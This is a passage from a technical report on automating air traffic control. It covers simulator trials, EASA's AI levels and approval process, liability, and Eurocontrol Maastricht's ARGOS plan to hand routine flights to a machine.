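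Some of the advice has to contain planted errors of the kind the real tool might make, such as turning an aircraft towards a restricted area or recommending a climb that conflicts with a third flight. The trial must therefore take place in a simulator. Unlike the briefing at Shannon, this one should state that the tool can make mistakes. If twelve controllers each receive 100 pieces of advice, five of them wrong, the provider can observe 60 responses to errors.

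Errors in the trial should be rare enough that controllers get used to good advice. If every third solution is bad, they will check everything and seem more vigilant than they would be in service. de Rooij (2025) opens a thesis on air traffic control automation with Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond will rarely respond when it matters.

Two-minute runs show only first reactions, so controllers need longer with the tool. The provider should ask them what they would accept at three points: before they try the tool, after the first day and after several weeks. Experience can lower acceptance as well as raise it. Once the tool is in service, the provider should log how often controllers open it, how much of its advice they follow and how quickly they respond, and should talk to those who stop using it. None of the experiments in this section followed controllers through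 months of live traffic, so each provider will have to collect this evidence itself.

**A rule fixed beforehand.** With so many measures, a provider that wants the tool can always find one that looks good. It should therefore write down what counts as a pass, and what it will do otherwise, before the first run:

| Question | Example of a rule | What to do if the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do controllers follow good advice? | Their acceptance rate is at most ten percentage points below the rate for their own solutions | Find out which advice they reject and why, then change the tool or its authority |
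| Do they reject bad advice? | They catch at least 57 of the 60 planted errors | Improve the explanation of each solution, or drop the advice that is hardest to check |
| Do they still check when busy? | They catch errors as often in heavy traffic as in light traffic | Limit the traffic, or withhold advice that leaves no time for a check |
| Do they keep using it? | After three months, at least 80% of controllers still use it on most shifts | Watch them at work before offering more training |

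The rule on errors matters most, because a controller who accepts everything would pass the first test. The provider should also count missed errors for each controller, since three spread across twelve controllers could be bad luck, but three by the same person probably mean that person is not checking.

Even a tool that passes every rule may not be safe. If controllers caught all 60 planted errors, the true rate at which they miss errors could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose the tool gives bad advice once in a thousand times and controllers miss one error in twenty. They would then accept wrong advice once in every 20,000 pieces, or about every 40 days at a centre that handles 500 a day. Short-term conflict alert and the pilots would catch some of these cases, but the number has to come from the safety assessment.

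## Getting approval for a tool that decides or acts

A provider needs permission to use a tool with live traffic, even if the tool did well in tests with the provider's own controllers and the Master Plan gives a date for it. Under European aviation law, the provider has to show that the change is safe, and the competent authority can stop it. EASA has written additional guidance for tools that learn from data. The more authority the tool has, the more the provider has to do under this guidance.

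### From a planned change to an approved one

The main law is Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers changes to a provider's "functional system". EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) describes this system as a combination of procedures, people and equipment, so the assessment of a change includes the human role. If a provider removes the key press before a clearance goes out, it changes a procedure and a controller's task. It has to assess that change even if the software that computes the clearance stays the same.

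In outline, the provider takes five steps:

1. It describes the change, including any new tasks for controllers, and notifies its competent authority, which decides whether to review it.
2. It identifies hazards, such as a clearance that creates a new conflict, and sets the safety criteria that the changed system has to meet.
3. It analyses the risks and compares them with the criteria, allowing for the uncertainty in its estimates.
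4. It sets requirements for equipment, procedures and training, and verifies that the finished system meets them.
5. It decides what to monitor in service, so that it will notice if an assumption behind the assessment turns out to be wrong.

If the authority chooses to review the change, the tool cannot enter service until the authority approves it. Otherwise, the provider may put the tool into service after completing its own assessment. A tool that takes over decisions is an obvious candidate for review, but one already in use in a control room may not have been examined by the authority.

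The provider needs its trial results for the third step, including an estimate of how many errors controllers might still miss in service even if they caught every planted error in the simulator.

A second set of rules, adopted in 2023, covers the equipment. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 requires ground systems to have a certificate, a declaration or a statement of compliance, depending on the equipment. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce these systems. A conflict-resolution tool would probably need a certificate, the strictest of the three, because it helps to keep aircraft apart. EASA is still adding to the guidance on how to comply. According to its *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025), a consultation on new material for Regulation 2023/1768 ran until 23 January 2026.

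The provider still has to make its own assessment of a certified tool. The manufacturer can show that the tool computes safe climbs under stated conditions, but only the provider can show that controllers working in its sectors will notice when one of those conditions no longer holds.

### EASA's six levels

EASA's AI levels start from the same four functions as LOAT. EASA then adds the question of authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval. In the 2024 concept paper, the levels run as follows, with the controller as the user:

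| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The controller, using information that the AI has gathered or analysed | There is no machine decision to override | The controller judges the information |
| 1B, human assistance | The controller, with options from the AI | The controller can reject the advice | The controller judges the advice |
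| 2A, cooperation | The controller, or the AI under the controller's direction | The controller, for every decision and action | The controller, who can cross-check every decision |
| 2B, collaboration | The AI takes some decisions with relative independence | The controller, for every action | The controller, who shares a picture of the situation with the AI |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The AI | The controller, where safety or security requires it | The AI raises an alert, and the controller oversees from a distance |
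| 3B, non-supervised automation | The AI | Nobody during the operation | No user is involved |

The user keeps full authority up to 2A, partial authority at 2B and limited authority at 3A.

LOAT rates each function separately, whereas EASA gives the whole system one fixed level, the highest it reaches. EASA warns against splitting a system into small functions, because the user may never have been meant to supervise some of them. An applicant who is unsure should assume the higher level.

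Software that doesn't use AI has no AI level, however much authority it is given, but the service provider must still assess it as a change to the functional system.

The AI level also indicates little about how dangerous a failure would be. Air traffic management uses software assurance levels (SWAL) for that, from 1 (the most demanding) to 4. EASA points out that even a level 1A application can be safety critical. For instance, controllers may rely on a learned prediction of climb rates to keep aircraft apart.

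This second scale sets the tighter limit for now. EASA will initially accept supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) only in components at SWAL 3 or 4. It will accept unsupervised learning (finding patterns without such answers) only at SWAL 4. It cites limited experience and the lack of agreed ways to meet its hardest objectives. A level 2A tool that hands flights over to the next sector might therefore be easier to approve than a level 1A tool on which separation depends.

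### What a higher level adds

For every AI application, the provider has to describe who will use the system, for what, and in which conditions, and has to involve users in its design and approval. It also has to assess safety, information security and ethics. EASA's ethics assessment includes the risk that users lose their skills or rely on the system too much.

Monitoring in service starts at level 1A too. EASA wants the applicant to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods beforehand, record the necessary data, and look for trends that erode safety margins. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for which this would matter, which predicts which landing aircraft will break off their approach and go around. In Europe, about 3 in 1,000 approaches end this way. Suppose the tool predicted all three but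 also gave a warning for 2% of the others. Controllers would get 23 warnings, 20 of them false. If a change of procedures at the airport then raised the error rate even slightly, the tool could become useless.

EASA applies other objectives only from level 1B, 2A or 2B upward, so each level adds to the list. Explanation is the clearest example of why. At 1B, a controller has to judge a recommended climb, so it helps to see which aircraft rule out the alternatives. At 2A, the controller also needs to know what the tool is about to do, early enough to stop it. At 2B, the controller and the tool have to share situation awareness and be able to redistribute tasks while they work. A controller with fifteen seconds to decide could not use a full account of a neural network's calculations, and EASA distinguishes explanations for controllers from the much more detailed ones that developers and accident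 investigators need.

Human oversight also becomes more demanding. At level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action of the system. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and the experiments on takeover after failures justify that question.

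At higher levels, the provider is also more likely to need a separate layer of protection. This could be a conventional program that monitors the AI's output and takes over if necessary, or a switch that lets the controller turn the function off. EASA allows this layer to make up for gaps in explaining the model or verifying how it learned, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

### One tool in three versions

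Suppose a machine-learning tool finds that two flights will converge and selects a thousand-foot climb for one of them. A provider could introduce it in three versions. The ratings below are inferences from the published definitions, and a competent authority could disagree. All three versions would have the same ratings in columns A and B of LOAT, probably A5 and B5.

| Version | LOAT, columns C and D | Probable EASA level |
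|---|---|---|
| Advice: the controller decides and speaks the clearance over the radio | C2, D0 | 1B |
| Consent: the tool sends the clearance after the controller approves it or enters another | C2, D4 | 2A |
| Veto: the tool sends the clearance after fifteen seconds unless the controller objects | C4, D6 | 2B, possibly 3A |

The advice version is easy to classify, but the consent version is less clear. EASA places automatic execution in 2A even when the user has made the decision. However, it also notes that a level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically, and it excludes tasks done by ordinary software from the classification. A provider whose existing data link system sends the message could therefore argue for 1B. The rule about doubtful cases favours 2A, which is also the level that the SESAR Joint Undertaking matches to this division of work.

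The veto version is harder to classify, but 2B fits better than 2A. The tool no longer needs approval, so by EASA's definition it has some authority, and at 2A the user is supposed to have all of it. The veto does closely resemble one of EASA's examples for 2A, an aircraft that decides to continue an automatic landing while the pilot remains free to go around. 2B is still an awkward fit, because EASA's example for that level is a virtual co-pilot that discusses strategy in ordinary language, whereas this tool uses a timer to limit how long the controller has to veto.

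Heavier traffic could move the same software up another level. A controller with eight aircraft can probably look at each proposed clearance within fifteen seconds. With twenty aircraft, some clearances will go out while the controller is talking to another pilot. If this happens often, the controller cannot really intervene in every action, and EASA calls that ability "a strong prerequisite" for level 2. The tool would then be closer to level 3A, which the 2024 guidance does not cover. A provider that wants approval for a veto version should therefore test it at the traffic it plans to handle and measure how many clearances controllers look at before the time runs out.

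The assurance level may also rise, because the veto version issues a bad clearance unless someone reacts, whereas in the advice version a controller has to read it out first. If the safety assessment showed that the learned component now needed SWAL 2, EASA would not accept it at first, whatever its AI level. The provider could add a conventional program that blocks any clearance leading to a conflict, but that might not help with this limit, because EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component.

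### What EASA has settled by late 2026

EASA has published guidance and proposals for AI, but its trustworthiness framework is not yet in the rules for air traffic management:

| Document | Date | AI levels | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Guidance that applicants may use until there are rules |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | 1 and 2 | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI |
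| Second notice of proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Depends on the proposal | Meant to bring the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds level 3 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

EASA proposed the specifications in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which is to apply to aviation largely through aviation's own rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal is also meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA's conference paper of September 2026 still described the specifications as proposed and did not mention a second notice.

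EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, lists the rules on controller licensing and ground equipment among those concerned. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the work in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. Providers do not have to wait for it to finish, because EASA considers level 1 and level 2 AI in air traffic management possible under the existing regulations. According to its AI roadmap, EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

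Level 3 is much less settled. The draft Issue 03 explores it, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that reason from stored knowledge. EASA (2026) describes operations in which the user may be elsewhere or not present at all. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, a separate oversight system could take over the monitoring from a person. That claim is worth checking against the final text before planning such a tool.

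EASA has also begun to use a level 0 for AI that processes information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision. This could be confusing, because level 0 in the 2025 Master Plan corresponds to EASA's level 1A.

### The conditions of controllers and pilots

*Automation in the field of Air Traffic Management* (2015) set out conditions for automation long before EASA wrote its levels. The white paper came from an informal group made up of the aircraft maker Airbus, the European group of controllers' unions ATCEUC, the European pilots' association ECA and the controllers' federation IFATCA. The group strongly supported more automation and suggested starting with better conflict detection, checks on possible clearances, and chores such as frequency changes.

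Their main condition was that a human decision must always take precedence over the system, whatever the level of automation, and especially when something has gone wrong. Drawing on experience in the cockpit, they also named three things that automation depends on:

- software and hardware developed to an adequate assurance level;
- data of known quality, so that the system can tell when to switch to a degraded or emergency mode;
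- procedures that make good use of the new functions, with the training to support them.

They wanted controllers, providers and industry to work together to identify the most serious failures and the fallbacks, and to describe in detail what people and systems would do in each. They wanted this done in the early research phases, before anyone decided to build a realistic prototype.

The veto version above could formally meet the main condition, because the controller's objection stops the clearance. EASA's level 3B could not, because no human is there to decide. Level 3A is the difficult case, because a human decision would still take precedence, but the system is designed so that people seldom make one.

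The federation has since become more critical of the idea of levels and of handing tasks to machines one by one. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) contains draft guidance that treats designers, technology and controllers as one system. It says that removing the human operator is unfeasible, and argues that controllers should have active roles because more advanced systems depend more on the person who has to deal with surprises. Its four-step procedure is to explain why the project is needed, identify which controller skills it affects, analyse the mental work involved, and test.

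The first step is a useful addition to the official process. A safety assessment tests whether a change is safe enough, so a provider can pass it with a tool that nobody needs. The draft is less helpful on when a machine may act alone. If controllers must always have an active role, a provider could never let them stop watching a group of routine flights, however well the machine handled them.

### Who is liable when no controller decided

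EASA considers accountability unchanged at levels 1 and 2, so the user remains accountable for the operation even at 2B. This is reasonable for the consent version of the tool, where a controller approved the clearance, but harder to defend for the veto version, where the controller may be accountable for a clearance that went out while they were dealing with another aircraft. For level 3, EASA acknowledges that future guidance will have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability. Its 2026 conference paper still lists, as a question for regulators to ask, who remains responsible under advanced automation.

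SESAR research on liability produced the "legal case", a method for examining during design who could be liable if a system fails. The answer may change under the Maastricht centre's plan to let a machine handle routine flights. If the machine cleared one of those flights into a conflict and a controller had approved the clearance, an investigation would start with the controller's decision. But if the controller was not expected to look at the clearance, there would be no decision of theirs to examine, unless they ignored an alert.

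Liability could then move to the organisations behind the system. The provider chose which flights the machine may handle, set the staffing and trained the controllers. The producer may have supplied a faulty algorithm or failed to state its limits. If the machine acted on wrong data from an airline or another centre, that organisation could be involved too. The 2015 white paper had already called for such outside data to have a clear legal status. How liability would be divided depends on contracts and national law, so this shift is likely but not settled.

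IFATCA reaches a similar position by different reasoning. In its guidance, it rejects the distinction between human and technical failure because people design, build and use the technology. It sees the remaining task as apportioning responsibility among those people.

This shift would relieve controllers, but it would also give providers and producers a reason to resist. They could keep a controller nominally in charge of flights that nobody can realistically watch, so there is still someone to blame. A written rule on when the controller must monitor the machine, and when they may give their full attention to other traffic, would make that harder.

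Several other questions have no answer in the rules or in EASA's 2024 guidance. Neither sets a minimum time for a veto or a minimum share of clearances that a controller must actually check for a tool to count as level 2. The guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, not those that keep learning in service. EASA wants licences to take account of AI, but controllers do not yet know what they would have to demonstrate to supervise a machine. Until there are rules, each provider has to propose its own answers and persuade its competent authority to accept them. EASA advises regulators to hold early, non-binding discussions with applicants, and a provider would do well to ask for one before paying for the software.

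## Handing over routine flights first: the Maastricht programme

A provider with permission to let a machine act by itself can start by having it do a little more of the work on every flight, or all of the work on a few flights. Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre plans to start with a few flights, using a system it is developing called ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System). The centre is a demanding place to try this because of its traffic, which reached 1,829,242 flights in 2025, or about 5,000 a day (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

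### Path A and Path B

In 2017, the centre studied its own use of automation, and it listed the findings in a presentation, EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019). The centre found that it had been developing products without a systematic approach to automation, and that the further it automated, the more problems arose. It also questioned whether automating human tasks one at a time would ever produce a fully automated system.

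The centre then compared two routes to full automation. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, sets them out using three stages borrowed from the debate about self-driving cars:

1. People make the decisions, and tools help them decide faster.
2. The machine makes most of the decisions, and people monitor it.
3. The machine makes all the decisions, and only the system itself and a few engineers supervise it.

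On Path A, the provider gradually automates more functions for all traffic, so every controller eventually works in the second stage. On Path B, the provider introduces the third stage early, but only in a narrow set of simple situations, which it then widens. All other traffic stays in the first stage until the set includes it.

Car companies have tried two approaches to automation, according to de Rooij's (2025) Delft University of Technology thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*. Tesla has gradually added functions to its driver assistance. Waymo gave up on cars that need a driver on standby and built self-driving taxis that operate only in certain areas.

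Maastricht chose Path B mainly to avoid the second stage, because people are poor at monitoring a machine and then taking over. Monitoring may also save little work. De Rooij points out that a controller who checks a machine's solution may repeat the whole analysis, much like an instructor beside a trainee. Another reason for choosing Path B was that the centre considers long quiet periods unsuitable for people. Controllers found their work boring when traffic collapsed during the pandemic. Hendrickx expects that handing over routine flights will let controllers handle more traffic with less stress and spend more time training in the simulator.

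The comparison is slightly unfair to Path A because the centre defines the second stage as technology developed "without a sufficient consideration of operator needs", which makes bad design part of the definition. A provider could follow Path A and still consult its controllers properly. That would not remove the need for monitoring, though, which is the stronger argument for Path B.

### Three objectives, and only one of them on Path B

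The centre has three objectives for automation:

- to automate the planning that takes place before flights reach the sector;
- to support controllers in making and carrying out decisions in complex traffic;
- to automate separation fully in basic traffic.

The first objective depends on better forecasts. One example that Santurbano, then the centre's director, gave in a keynote was predicting how likely military activity is to restrict the airspace. The second objective keeps the controller in charge of every decision, so it belongs to the first stage that both paths share. Only the third objective follows Path B.

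ARGOS itself has several levels, which de Rooij lists as follows:

| ARGOS level | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Controls all flights |
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight, and sends approved plans to flights with data link | Approves a plan, rejects it or asks for another |
| 2 | Plans and controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls all other flights, and can take back any of ARGOS's flights |
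| 3 | Plans and controls every flight, and raises an alert when one is outside its "comfort zone" | Monitors when asked to, or takes the flight back |
| 4 | Controls all flights | Has no role |

The ARGOS levels differ from the Master Plan's in that the machine already has authority over some flights at ARGOS level 2. The centre's 2019 presentation also refers to an "ARGOS Level 8", which comes from an older ten-step scale.

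De Rooij rates ARGOS's own flights at level 2 as C6 and D7 on LOAT. C6 applies when the system does not show the controller its decision, yet in the same table ARGOS "presents" its plan. If controllers can always see the plan, C4 would be more accurate. The centre needs to settle this, because a controller routing a climbing aircraft past one of ARGOS's flights needs to know what that flight will do next.

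### Does Path B avoid the monitoring stage?

EUROCONTROL claims that controllers will not be "coerced into a monitoring role", even though they will be barely aware of what ARGOS does with basic traffic. The centre argues that controllers already do not follow every aircraft all the time, and that ARGOS will be able to draw their attention back when necessary.

The first reason is partly true. Maastricht controllers sometimes let a flight crossing an empty part of their sector go straight to the next sector, but only after checking that it is clear of other traffic. The next controller then looks after it. ARGOS would do that check itself, and no other controller would be following the flight.

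The second is still a promise. It works only if ARGOS recognises when it needs help, and does so early enough.

The claim also holds only for level 2, and only if controllers may stop watching the machine's flights. At level 1, controllers have to judge a plan for every flight, as on Path A. De Rooij expects the centre to introduce this level gradually to build trust before it moves on to the others. At level 3, the machine controls the whole sector and people monitor on request, which is very close to the stage that Path B is supposed to skip.

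The idea for ARGOS came from a wish to automate control between one and three in the morning, and EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* still gives night traffic as an example of when the system might act by itself. Handing over a whole quiet sector keeps machine-controlled flights apart from human-controlled ones, but it leaves the controller with nothing to do except wait for an alert, unless that person can leave the desk. Handing over only the basic flights during the day keeps the controller busy, but the machine and the controller then handle different flights in the same sector.

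### Spacing that grows with the look-ahead time

ARGOS first has to keep its traffic free of conflicts. It should also send each flight directly to its exit point if possible, climb it to its exit level as soon as possible and delay any descent as long as possible. It has to sequence flights at the exit, keep them inside the sector and find stable solutions, so that it does not keep changing its plan for a flight.

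The spacing that counts as "free of conflicts" depends on how far ahead ARGOS is predicting:

| Look-ahead time | Required spacing, 2019 | Required spacing, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| 1 minute | 5.5 | 6 |
| 8 minutes | 6.5 | 8 |

Suppose ARGOS predicts that two flights at the same level will pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes. That is more than the legal minimum of 5 miles, but less than the 8 miles now required that far ahead, so ARGOS has to change the path of at least one flight. Under the 2019 values, it would not have had to change either path.

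The extra distance allows for errors in the prediction. If the wind along one aircraft's track is 15 knots stronger than forecast, the aircraft will be 2 miles from the position ARGOS predicted after eight minutes. The predicted 7 miles could then shrink to little more than 5. Over one minute, the same wind error moves the aircraft by only a quarter of a mile, so a smaller margin is enough.

A larger margin also means more unnecessary clearances. If the required spacing rises evenly between one and eight minutes ahead (the centre gives only the values in the table), a pair of flights whose predicted separation stays at 7 miles becomes acceptable about four and a half minutes ahead. A controller might have waited until then, but ARGOS would already have moved an aircraft that was never going to lose separation. Wider spacing puts more pairs of flights in potential conflict, so fewer flights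 can count as basic.

Better predictions would allow smaller margins. The centre wants ARGOS to estimate climb rates and speeds with a model trained on past flights, using details such as aircraft type, airline, airports and temperature. A provider should check the spacing values against its own prediction errors before copying them, because the values suit a particular predictor in particular airspace.

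### Checking that the aircraft does what ARGOS told it

When a controller speaks a clearance, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. ARGOS sends its clearances by data link. Hendrickx describes how it would check them against what the aircraft reports:

| Clearance | What the ground system compares it with |
|---|---|
| Climb or descend | The level that the crew has selected, which the transponder reports |
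| New route | The predicted path that the aircraft's flight management computer sends down |
| New transponder code | The code that the aircraft transmits |
| New radio frequency | A report that requires a newer data link standard |

If ARGOS clears a flight to 35,000 feet and the transponder reports a selected level of 34,000, the system can detect the mistake before the aircraft levels off at the wrong height. The provider has to decide whether ARGOS should then resend the clearance, alert the controller or hand the flight back. The check cannot show that the clearance itself was right, because a crew that selects a dangerous level as instructed will still pass.

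For routes, the check depends on equipment that most aircraft still lack. CANSO's *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world's most advanced controller-pilot communication system* describes a system the centre has installed, in which controllers set up "electronic contracts" with aircraft that then report their route and altitude. But de Rooij reports that in 2024 only about 130 of the centre's 5,500 daily flights made such a connection. The forecast for 2026 was 800, or about 15%. If a provider required this check for every route clearance, it would exclude most flights, however simple. A provider could instead begin with clearances to climb and descend.

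Data link is also too slow for emergencies. International rules require urgent instructions to be given by voice radio, so an automated system limited to data link has to resolve conflicts well in advance or leave them to the controller.

### How controllers took part

Controllers have worked on ARGOS from the start through the SMART Team. According to the 2019 presentation, they should be able to tell from the screen why a flight is on a heading instead of flying directly to its exit, why it hasn't started to climb, what climb rate ARGOS assumed, and whether two flights are free of conflict. An early version of the prototype had a window for this information.

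ARGOS is meant to make decisions that a controller would recognise, without copying any individual's style. This approach seems right for flights the controller is not supposed to follow, because matching a controller's own style (strategic conformance) matters most when someone has to approve each solution.

Hendrickx reports that controllers are willing to discuss automation and do not see it as a threat. He heads development at the centre, so this is a manager's view, and he cites no survey. The Delft experiments provide more direct evidence, but they also have close ties to the programme. Adam Tisza, who worked on the strategy at Maastricht, contributed to the thesis, and the experiments used the centre's own controllers.

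### Which flights are basic?

Handing over flights that cross a sector at a constant level saves controllers little work, because they already give these flights little attention. Pure overflights are also fairly scarce at Maastricht, where 80% of the traffic climbs or descends. However, a flight that climbs in one sector may stay level in the next, so the centre could find more basic flights by assessing each flight sector by sector.

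de Rooij first tested which flights controllers would hand over if they could choose. Six Maastricht controllers, with an average of almost fifteen years of experience, each worked the same 90 minutes of simulated traffic in two combined sectors. There were 104 flights, and 67 of them had the same entry and exit level. The controllers could hand any flight to a simple rule-based program, which was not ARGOS, and take it back at any time. Machine-controlled flights were blue on the screen and the controllers' own flights were green.

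The screen also suggested an allocation for each flight. For two controllers, the suggestion depended on whether the flight had to change level by more than 2,000 feet. For two, it depended on which sector the flight entered first, and for two, it put either all flights or none under machine control. Most controllers ignored the suggestions, but the typical share of traffic under machine control still ranged from 58% to 94%.

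The controllers had control for only 23% of the flight time but gave 51% of the clearances. Many briefly took a flight back, gave it a clearance and returned it to the program, partly because the program could change a flight's level but could not offer a shorter route. The controllers' reported workload did not fall as they handed over more flights, though traffic was light for this setup and nobody had to use the radio.

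All six agreed that complicated climbs and descents should stay with a human, and they preferred to hand over overflights. Three of them rejected dividing the work by sector. They also tended to hand a flight over once it had finished climbing or descending, so a complex flight could become basic ten minutes later.

In a later experiment, controllers saw snapshots of real traffic with one flight added and rated how complex that flight was. Their ratings differed in the middle of the scale but reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. The most important factor was whether the flight might come close to others in both place and time. de Rooij concludes that a provider may not need a separate allocation rule for each controller.

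The final and most realistic experiment, based on the Brussels sectors, compared two rules for assigning flights, one based on traffic flow and the other on likely interactions with other flights. Controllers preferred the interaction rule, which was also slightly more efficient. However, the flow rule is much easier to explain and certify, so a small gain in efficiency may not persuade a provider to choose the interaction rule.

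Maastricht has also worked on this problem. In 2019, it was training a model on experimental data to identify when a flight is basic and which factors contribute.

If a flight's classification as basic depends on its interactions with other flights, that classification can change as traffic moves. An overflight stops being basic when a departure climbs towards its level, and becomes basic again once the departure has passed. A rule that reacts to every such change would keep transferring flights between controller and automation, while one that reacts slowly would leave the automation handling flights that are no longer basic.

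Heavy traffic makes this harder. Suppose the provider wants any two flights that interact to have the same controller, human or machine. If flight A interacts with B, and B with C, all three must have the same controller. In a busy sector, such chains could link most of the traffic, leaving few basic flights when controllers most need relief.

### When a basic flight meets a complex one

Even a good rule cannot keep the two groups of flights completely apart. De Rooij uses the term "mixed conflict" for a conflict between an aircraft controlled by the machine and one controlled by the human controller.

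In the first experiment, controllers had to solve all mixed conflicts themselves. They noticed most of them in time, but one controller was surprised by a short-term conflict alert because the machine's aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft". All six said they paid less attention to blue flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. This supports Maastricht's claim that controllers can share a sector with a machine without watching everything it does. It also shows the risk of leaving them responsible for conflicts with flights they are not watching.

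Another experiment tested how quickly controllers take in a flight they have not been following. Ten Maastricht controllers looked at still pictures of two to four green flights, solved any conflicts, and then saw one or two blue flights appear. They had to say whether a blue flight now conflicted with a green one. The median time was 1.7 seconds with one new flight and 3.4 seconds with two.

de Rooij designed this as a worst case, because the controllers knew nothing about the blue flights beforehand. In one respect it was an easy case. A flight that suddenly appears on an almost empty screen attracts attention, and the controllers' eyes moved to it within about a third of a second. In a real sector, the blue flight would have been there for several minutes among many others. The times also come from each controller's fastest attempt at each picture, so they should not be used to set a minimum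 warning time.

A provider can assign mixed conflicts in several ways:

- The controller solves them, or hands over the second flight so that the machine can. Responsibility is clear, but the controller has to notice the conflict or receive an alert in time.
- The machine moves its own flight. The controller has less to do, but the solution may be inefficient because the machine can change only one of the two paths.
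- The machine proposes a solution, perhaps involving both flights, and the controller approves it. This could be more efficient, but brings back the checking that Path B is meant to reduce.
- An algorithm finds the flight that can avoid the other with the least disruption, and whoever controls that flight acts.

The provider must decide whether the machine or the controller resolves a conflict between their flights. Suppose a machine-controlled flight is level at 35,000 feet and a departure under the controller is climbing towards 37,000. The machine descends its flight to 34,000 feet while the controller stops the departure at 34,000. Either action alone would have solved the conflict, but together they put both aircraft at the same level.

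de Rooij recommends that the machine should be able to resolve mixed conflicts, issue the same instructions as controllers and know the agreements with neighbouring sectors. This would remove much of the need to take flights back, but it also means that a machine which handles only simple flights still has to be good at difficult ones.

The experiments left out wind, pilots who respond late and failures of the automation. They support the idea that controllers would accept a shared sector, but provide much less evidence about how safe it would be.

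### What was in service in 2026

Maastricht has put parts of the project into service, but the controller still chooses and sends each clearance. Since 2020, the menus in which controllers enter clearances have used colours to mark occupied flight levels. In 2024, the centre added the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD), which shows which combinations of heading and altitude will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes.

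ARGOS as a whole was still a prototype. Hendrickx showed version 2.19 in 2023, and EUROCONTROL's *Contract Award Notice* (2026) records a contract, signed on 23 July 2026, for a programmer to work on "ARGOS PROTO" for up to three years.

Letting ARGOS act by itself was only a plan. The *ARGOS Factsheet*, on Eurocontrol's website in August 2026, describes it as a vision of the next generation and says that current tools only detect conflicts, which seems out of date now that LORD displays solutions. The centre's 2025 review, published in January 2026, mentions automation only as a technology to explore and does not name ARGOS. Eurocontrol does not appear to have announced any trial in which ARGOS clears real aircraft without a controller's approval.

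Maastricht has chosen Path B, but the tools in daily use so far belong to the stage that Path B shares with Path A.

### Path B beside the Master Plan

The Master Plan looks like Path A up to level 3, but level 4 looks more like Path B because its scope is predefined. The Maastricht programme aims to move a few flights almost directly to something like level 4 and leave the rest at a lower level.

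| | 2025 Master Plan | Maastricht's Path B |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider hands over first | Finding the best solution and carrying it out, with the controller's approval | All the work on basic flights |
| What has to be true first | For level 4, the machine does as well as or better than when a human is involved | The flight counts as basic, and ARGOS can meet the spacing and other requirements |
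| Who can reverse it | The controller, but any intervention returns the system to level 3 | The controller, who can take back a single flight |
| How the machine's share grows | By level, with target dates | By adding more kinds of flight |

Path B has a practical advantage when a controller intervenes. At ARGOS level 2, the controller takes back one flight and ARGOS keeps the rest, whereas the Master Plan is unclear about how much traffic the controller would take back.

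Path B also makes it easier for a provider to start small, for example with level overflights that have the right equipment and no predicted interactions, at quiet times of day. The provider would need a safety case for those flights only, but it would have to cover everything that can happen to them, including a pilot asking to descend because of turbulence.

The programme's weak point is that Maastricht has published requirements for how ARGOS should handle a flight, but no test that it must pass before it receives more kinds of flight. Without one, the provider could reach level 3, where a controller monitors a whole sector, through a series of small extensions and without ever deciding to. Before adding climbing flights, for example, a provider could require a certain number of months with overflights and set limits on how often controllers took flights back, how often basic flights became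 complex without warning, and how many mixed conflicts ended in a short-term alert. If the results exceeded those limits, the provider would keep the set of flights as it was or reduce it.

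## Returning control to the controller

Reducing the machine's share of the traffic means giving flights back to controllers, sometimes at short notice. At level 4 of the 2025 Master Plan, where the machine acts alone within a predefined scope, the system has to suggest a lower level when it risks leaving that scope. The suggestion helps only under four conditions:

- The system recognises the limit before it crosses it.
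- The controller gets enough warning.
- The controller knows the traffic, or can get to know it in the time available.
- One person can handle that traffic without the machine.

Controllers may get half an hour's warning of a line of thunderstorms but none of a failed data link. A long warning helps with the last two conditions, because the controller can study the flights and neighbouring sectors can send fewer new ones.

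A controller may also reject the suggestion or fail to notice it. The provider therefore has to set a safe default for what the machine does if nobody answers.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

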